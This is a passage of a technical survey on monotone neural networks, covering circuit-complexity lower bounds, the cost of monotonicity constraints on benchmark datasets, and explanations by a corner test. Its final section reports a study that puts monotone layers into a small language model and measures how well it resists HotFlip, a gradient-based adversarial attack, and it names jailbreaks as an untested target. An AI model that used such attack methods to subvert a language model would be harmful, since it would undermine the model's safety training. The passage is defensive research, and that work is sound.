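neurons. With ten features, L = 1 and an error of 0.1, that is about 10¹⁶. Unrestricted networks also need enormous size to approximate arbitrary functions of many features, so this number alone does not show what monotonicity costs. The cost appears only for monotone functions that have small unrestricted models.

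Fitting data can require more neurons in a monotone threshold network than in an unrestricted one. Suppose n examples form a chain, each at least as high as the one before in every feature, and all have different labels. Once a threshold unit with non-negative weights switches on along the chain, it stays on, so each new label requires another unit to switch on, and the first layer needs about n units. An unrestricted threshold network can fit the same examples with a number of neurons proportional to √n if they are not too close together.

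The number of layers can also grow. Suppose a team's backlog changes by xᵢ jobs on day i but never falls below zero. After n days, the backlog is

mₙ = ReLU(xₙ + mₙ₋₁), with m₀ = 0.

This formula is a ReLU network with non-negative weights and one layer per day. Bakaev and colleagues prove that no network with non-negative weights and fewer ReLU layers computes the backlog exactly. They cite a 2026 result that two ReLU layers are always enough if the weights can also be negative.

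Circuit complexity provides examples of much larger gaps. Monotone circuits, which use AND and OR gates but no NOT gates, can compute every monotone Boolean function, but sometimes they need far more gates than general circuits do. One example is perfect matching, the problem of deciding whether a group of people can be divided into pairs who know each other. Adding acquaintances never makes this impossible, so the function is monotone, and general circuits of polynomial size can compute it. *Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Monotone Span Programs* notes that Razborov showed in 1985 that monotone circuits for this problem need more than polynomial size.

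*The Gap Between Monotone and Non-Monotone Circuit Complexity Is Exponential* (Tardos, 1987) widens that gap by combining two earlier results. In one of them, Alon and Boppana built on Razborov's work to show that monotone circuits need exponential size to distinguish networks containing a large group of people who all know each other from networks that need only a few rooms to keep all acquaintances apart. Everyone in such a group needs a separate room, so the number of rooms needed is never smaller than the size of the largest group.

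The second result is a polynomial-time method for computing a number that always lies between the size of the group and the number of rooms, although both are NP-hard to compute. Tardos uses it to define a function that also lies between these two numbers and never falls when two more people get to know each other. A monotone circuit for this function could distinguish the two kinds of network, so it must be exponentially large, whereas a general circuit of polynomial size can compute the same function.

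Mikulincer and Reichman show the same gap for neural networks. They extend the Tardos function from yes/no features to features between 0 and 1 by treating each feature as the probability of a yes and taking the function's average value. The resulting function h is still monotone. For some α > 0, a threshold network with non-negative weights needs at least e^(d^α) neurons to approximate h with error below 1/2 everywhere, where d is the number of features. An unrestricted threshold network can approximate h to within any fixed ε > 0 using a number of neurons polynomial in d.

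The lower-bound proof converts the monotone network into a monotone circuit. On yes/no inputs, h takes whole-number values, so rounding the network's output gives the exact answer. A polynomial number of AND and OR gates can replace each threshold unit whose weights are non-negative. A small monotone network would therefore give a small monotone circuit for the Tardos function, but no such circuit exists. The unrestricted network implements the small general circuit with threshold units and estimates the average from a polynomial number of samples.

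Switching to another activation does not avoid the problem. Later work proved exponential lower bounds for functions like Tardos's even when each gate can compute any non-decreasing function of two real numbers. A unit with non-negative weights can be built from such gates, which add the weighted inputs one at a time and then apply the activation. The maxima and minima in a min-max network can also be built from them.

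### What greater expressive power costs the corner test

The corner test works for all of these architectures because it relies only on the model's monotonicity. An explanation takes two evaluations per feature however expressive the model is, although a more expressive model makes each evaluation slower. With 60 features, an explanation takes 120 evaluations. A single linear function needs 60 multiplications per evaluation, or 7,200 in total. A min-max network with 1,000 linear functions needs about 7.2 million, which is still trivial for a computer.

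If a monotone network needs exponential size, each evaluation takes exponential time, so needing only a few evaluations doesn't make the network practical to explain. But the corner test only requires the model as a whole to be monotone, not every part of it. On yes/no inputs, the small general circuit for the Tardos function is a monotone model even though it contains NOT gates, and two evaluations per feature are enough to explain its output. The exponential size comes from guaranteeing monotonicity gate by gate. A smaller model needs some other proof that it is monotone, such as the mathematical argument Tardos gives for this function or the solver-based certification of Liu and colleagues.

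Some verification questions become harder in the more expressive architectures. When only the total change to an input is limited, one direction of change is easy to check for convex networks, and the opposite direction is easy to check for concave ones. An architecture that allows both kinds of network includes the hard cases of each, so neither direction can be checked in polynomial time for all its networks unless P = NP.

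## Accuracy lost in practice, and models monotone in only some features

The fully monotone networks that El Harzli and colleagues trained to test their explanation algorithm were less accurate than the best networks of the time. Their root-mean-square error on Blog Feedback was 0.175, against a previous best of 0.158, and their accuracy on Loan Defaulter was 60%, against 65.2%. Liu and colleagues achieved both of the better results with networks that were monotone in only 8 of the 276 blog features and 5 of the 28 loan features.

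The gap therefore comes from constraining every feature instead of only those whose effect has a clear direction. *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks* (Nolte, Kitouni and Williams, 2023) lists the five monotone features in the loan data. The predicted risk of default should not fall when bankruptcies or the debt-to-income ratio rise, and should not rise with credit score, income or length of employment. The other 23 features include the applicant's zip code, and there is no reason to expect the risk to rise steadily with it.

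A fully monotone network might also do better than these did. Non-negative weights make the output rise with every feature, but debt and credit score should have opposite effects, and El Harzli and colleagues do not mention reversing the sign of any feature. They trained for only ten passes through the data, because they wanted to test the explanations and did not expect to match partially monotone networks.

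### Comparisons between monotone models

Later papers on monotone networks often use the same two datasets along with COMPAS, Heart Disease and Auto MPG (the fuel-consumption data). Sartor and colleagues compare nine monotone methods, seven of which have results for all five datasets. *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Krasnov, Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) adds MKAN, a monotone version of a network that learns a separate curve for each connection.

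| Dataset | Monotone features | Measure | Weakest of the nine | Best of the nine | MKAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 4 of 13 | Accuracy | 67.8% | 69.5% | 69.6% |
| Loan Defaulter | 5 of 28 | Accuracy | 63.7% | 65.4% | 65.5% |
| Heart Disease | 2 of 13 | Accuracy | 75% | 94% | 89.6% |
| Blog Feedback | 8 of 276 | RMSE | 0.176 | 0.149 | 0.154 |
| Auto MPG | 3 of 7 | Mean squared error | 13.34 | 7.34 | 6.7 |

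Many of the differences are too small to rank the methods. On COMPAS, five of the nine score between 69.2% and 69.5%, and repeated runs of one method typically vary by 0.1 or 0.2 points. MKAN's error on Auto MPG averages 6.7, with a spread of 4.2. Krasnov and colleagues warn that some of their very small spreads reflect a small number of runs. The datasets are also small, with 398 cars in Auto MPG and 6,172 people in COMPAS.

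The fully monotone network's error of 0.175 on Blog Feedback is within the range in the table, but its 60% accuracy on Loan Defaulter is below every other result. The blog comparison is rough, because Nolte and colleagues follow Liu and colleagues in excluding the tenth of posts with the most comments, while El Harzli and colleagues do not mention doing so.

These tasks may also be too simple to reveal what monotone networks cannot represent. On COMPAS, Nolte and colleagues reached 69.3% accuracy with a network of 37 parameters, while Liu and colleagues reached 68.8% with 23,112. On Loan Defaulter, Nolte and colleagues reached 65.3% with 69 parameters and a subset of the features, about the same as Liu and colleagues' network with 8,502. If so few parameters are enough, a more expressive architecture would improve accuracy little on these tasks.

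None of the nine methods is an unrestricted network, so these results do not show how much accuracy monotonicity costs.

### Comparisons with unconstrained models

*What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (Koklev, 2025) measures the loss in accuracy from monotonicity constraints in models that predict loan defaults and bankruptcies. Koklev trained boosted trees with and without the constraints on five public datasets, using the same data splits and the same search over settings. He constrained only features whose direction of effect was clear from economic reasoning and earlier research.

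The table gives the range across three software libraries. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Both columns show relative changes, and negative numbers mean the constraint helped.

| Dataset | Training cases | Constrained features | Loss in AUC (%) | Increase in Brier score (%) |
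|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 700 | 4 of 20 | −0.5 to 1.1 | −0.7 to 1.9 |
| Polish Bankruptcy | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.0 to 2.9 | 12.7 to 13.0 |
| Taiwan Credit | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.3 to 0.8 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| Lending Club | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0.0 to 0.1 | −0.2 to 0.1 |

The constraints reduced accuracy by almost nothing on the two largest datasets. They reduced it most on Polish Bankruptcy, where Koklev constrained 41 financial ratios and suggests that some of the constraints may conflict with the true relationships. That dataset is also fairly small and has few bankruptcies, and five datasets are not enough to tell which of these factors matters most. The German Credit test set has only 300 cases, and the results on it are compatible with no effect.

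The Lending Club and Loan Defaulter datasets contain loans from the same online marketplace. Constraining three features lowered the boosted trees' AUC by at most 0.1%, whereas the network with all 28 features constrained was about five percentage points less accurate than a partially monotone one. The models and measures differ, but the contrast suggests that the choice of features to constrain matters a lot. The Android malware detectors described earlier, which were monotone in every feature, also lost a large share of their F1 score.

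Some of the accuracy loss can also come from how a network enforces the constraint. *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints* (2026) trains an otherwise unrestricted network to be monotone. That network fitted the data better than one of similar size with monotonicity built in, and it met the constraint in all ten runs. However, the check covered only a dense grid of inputs, so it does not prove that the network is monotone between the grid points, which the corner test requires.

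### When the constraint improves a model

A constraint that holds in the population can reduce errors caused by noise in a sample. Suppose 60% of applicants with low incomes and 80% of those with high incomes repay their loans, but in a small sample the rates are 75% and 65%. The closest estimates that do not fall with income are 70% for both groups. Each estimate is then wrong by 10 points instead of 15.

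The same is true of any number of inputs. Let g be an estimate of the true function t, which is monotone, and let p be the monotone function closest to g in mean squared error. Every weighted average of p and t is also monotone, so moving from p towards t cannot bring us closer to g. The angle at p between the directions to g and t is therefore at least 90 degrees, so p is at least as close to t as g is.

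A false constraint can cause errors that more data will not correct. If the true repayment rates had been 75% and 65%, the constraint would have changed two correct estimates to 70%. When the constraint is true, its benefit tends to shrink as the data grow, because an unconstrained model can learn the right order from the data. This may be why the constraints made so little difference on Koklev's largest datasets.

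Experiments on COMPAS give this argument some support. In *Functional Gradient Flows for Constrained Sampling* (2024), a Bayesian neural network trained without the constraint was less accurate and violated monotonicity more. *Monotonicity for AI ethics and society* (2023) reports that neural additive models, the family that includes its monotone model, reached the same level of accuracy as an ordinary fully connected network.

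Krasnov and colleagues found a much larger benefit on artificial data, where the functions to learn were monotone polynomials with values between 0 and 1. With six features, MKAN had a median squared error of 0.05, while the unconstrained version had 16,063. Always predicting 0.5 would give a squared error of at most 0.25, so the unconstrained version had failed completely. The benefit would look smaller against a better unconstrained model.

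Sometimes the constraint is worth having even though it lowers the overall score. Nolte and colleagues designed their network for LHCb, a particle-physics experiment at CERN that must decide within moments which collisions to record. The physicists look for particles that travel a measurable distance before they decay. An unconstrained network rejected candidates that had travelled unusually far, which are the most interesting ones. The monotone network kept them but missed a few percent more of the particles overall, and LHCb adopted it.

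### Explaining a model that is monotone in only some features

Requiring monotonicity in only some features avoids false constraints, but it makes explanations take more computation to produce. The corner test fails for an unrestricted feature because its least favourable value may depend on the other features.

Suppose a set S leaves free some monotone features and k unrestricted yes/no features. For each of the 2ᵏ settings of the unrestricted ones, the model is monotone in the other free features, so evaluating its low and high corners is enough. S is sufficient exactly when all of these predictions are equal. The test therefore takes up to

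2 · 2ᵏ evaluations.

This count follows from the corner test and is not a published result. It is 16 evaluations for k = 3 and 2,097,152 for k = 20, which takes about two seconds at a million evaluations per second. A binary classifier needs half as many, because one corner is enough for each setting.

The number of evaluations the deletion algorithm needs now depends on the order in which it tests the features. Suppose a model has 40 monotone features and 20 unrestricted yes/no ones. If the algorithm tests the monotone features first, all the unrestricted ones are still fixed, so each test takes two evaluations. It then frees the unrestricted features one at a time. Freeing each one doubles the number of settings to check, but the algorithm has already checked half of them, so the whole explanation takes at most about 2.1 million evaluations.

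If the algorithm frees the unrestricted features first, each of the 40 later tests can take 2.1 million evaluations, or about 84 million in total. Testing the unrestricted features last takes fewer evaluations, but the explanation is then likely to contain more of them, because the algorithm tends to keep the features it tests last.

If the unrestricted features are continuous, a verifier cannot try all their values. It can instead find the model's lowest output with the free monotone features at their minimum, and its highest output with them at their maximum. The set is sufficient if both outputs give the same prediction. The verifier searches only over the unrestricted features, but this can still be intractable when there are many, because the model may behave like an arbitrary network in those features.

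One continuous feature is manageable for a ReLU network with one hidden layer. As that feature varies alone, the output is piecewise linear and can bend only where a hidden unit switches on or off. With 100 hidden units there are at most 100 bends, and the lowest and highest outputs can each be found at a bend or at an end of the feature's range. Checking both takes at most 204 evaluations if we can read the weights to locate the bends.

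The benchmark datasets have many unrestricted features. Even if these were all yes/no features, a test that let all of them vary would take up to 1,024 evaluations for COMPAS, about 17 million for Loan Defaulter, and about 10⁸¹ for Blog Feedback.

A lender can avoid this extra computation by keeping every unrestricted feature fixed and trying to free only the monotone ones. For Loan Defaulter, this takes at most 10 evaluations and shows, for example, whether a decision would stay the same for any income and credit score if no other feature changed. But the resulting set of fixed features always includes the 23 unrestricted ones, so it may be far from minimal.

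### Monotone stages inside larger networks

A network can also use unrestricted layers to learn features and a monotone stage to turn them into a prediction. Nolte and colleagues use a similar design for chest X-rays. ResNet18, an image-recognition network, converts each image into a list of numbers, and a second network with 1,043 parameters combines these with four facts about the patient to make a prediction that is monotone in two of those facts. The prediction was correct for 67.6% of patients when the researchers left ResNet18 unchanged, and for 70.0% when they trained both networks together.

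The guarantee covers the two facts because they go directly into the monotone part, but not the pixels, which first pass through ResNet18. For the same reason, a model can be monotone in time and unrestricted in its other inputs. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) uses a monotone network to predict the probability that an event has happened to a patient by a given time. This probability can never fall as time passes.

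If the final stage is monotone in all the learned features, the corner test can find a set of them that is sufficient for the prediction. This explanation has three limitations:

- It does not identify which pixels or words matter, and the learned features may have no clear meaning.
- The learned features all come from the same input and so depend on each other, which can make the explanation longer than necessary.
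- The test needs a lowest and a highest value for each learned feature. If these come from the training data, a new input can fall outside them and make the explanation false.

Putting the monotone stage first does not make the whole network monotone either. Take any function F whose slope in each feature is at least −c, for some positive number c, and define

s = x₁ + … + xₙ and u = F(x) + c·s.

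Both s and u = F(x) + c·s are monotone, the latter because c·s cancels any downward slope in F. But a later layer can recover F(x) by subtracting c·s from u, whether or not F is monotone.

Krasnov and colleagues prove a related result about networks that turn inputs into features. If a smooth network places the examples in a dataset in separate ball-shaped groups, some monotone network can produce the same grouping with at most twice as many features. Monotone early layers can therefore keep the information that later layers use, but they place little restriction on what the whole network can compute.

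### Monotone layers in a language model

Cooper, Nadali and colleagues (2026), in *Monotonicity as an Architectural Bias for Robust Language Models*, made parts of a transformer monotone. A transformer alternates attention layers, which combine information from different words, with feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. The researchers used T5-small, a model with about 60 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They replaced its feed-forward layers, which hold about 40% of the parameters, with layers of the form

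F(h) = h + A⁺g(Ah).

Here h is the list of numbers that represents a word at that point in the network. Multiplying h by the fixed matrix A gives its values along chosen directions, and A⁺ converts changes in those values back into changes to h. The function g is a small network with non-negative weights. If one list's values are at least as high as another's along every chosen direction, they remain so after the layer. The attention and normalisation layers stayed unrestricted.

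They compared this model with an ordinary T5-small, also fine-tuned to summarise news articles. ROUGE-L measures how closely a summary matches one written by a person. The HotFlip attack uses the model's gradients to choose up to five words or word fragments to replace. An attack counted as successful if it raised the model's loss by more than 10%.

| | Ordinary model | Model with monotone layers |
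|---|---|---|
| Validation loss | 2.21 | 2.54 |
| ROUGE-L, CNN/DailyMail articles | 25.0 | 24.2 |
| ROUGE-L, XSum articles | 13.3 | 12.9 |
| Successful HotFlip attacks | 63% | 19% |
| Average increase in loss under attack | 16.2% | 5.2% |

Summary quality dropped slightly, and the confidence intervals overlap. Successful attacks fell sharply, but that result comes from 100 articles and one trained copy of each model. Cooper and colleagues repeated the attack with two other random seeds and got identical results, but this does not show how much the outcome would vary if they retrained the models.

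HotFlip may also exaggerate the improvement. The researchers explain the improvement by saying that monotone layers can weaken the gradients the attack relies on. If so, an attack that does not use gradients might still succeed. They also tried adding a fixed string of words to the start of every article, but this raised the loss by less than 1% for all the models, so it does not settle the question. They present the method as a defence against jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety training, but did not test it against any.

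Cooper and colleagues do not claim that the whole model is monotone. Unrestricted attention layers can subtract one monotone quantity from another, as in the example with u and s. Words also have no natural order from low to high, so monotonicity in the input would first require defining when one text is higher than another. The corner test therefore cannot show which words are sufficient for the model's output.
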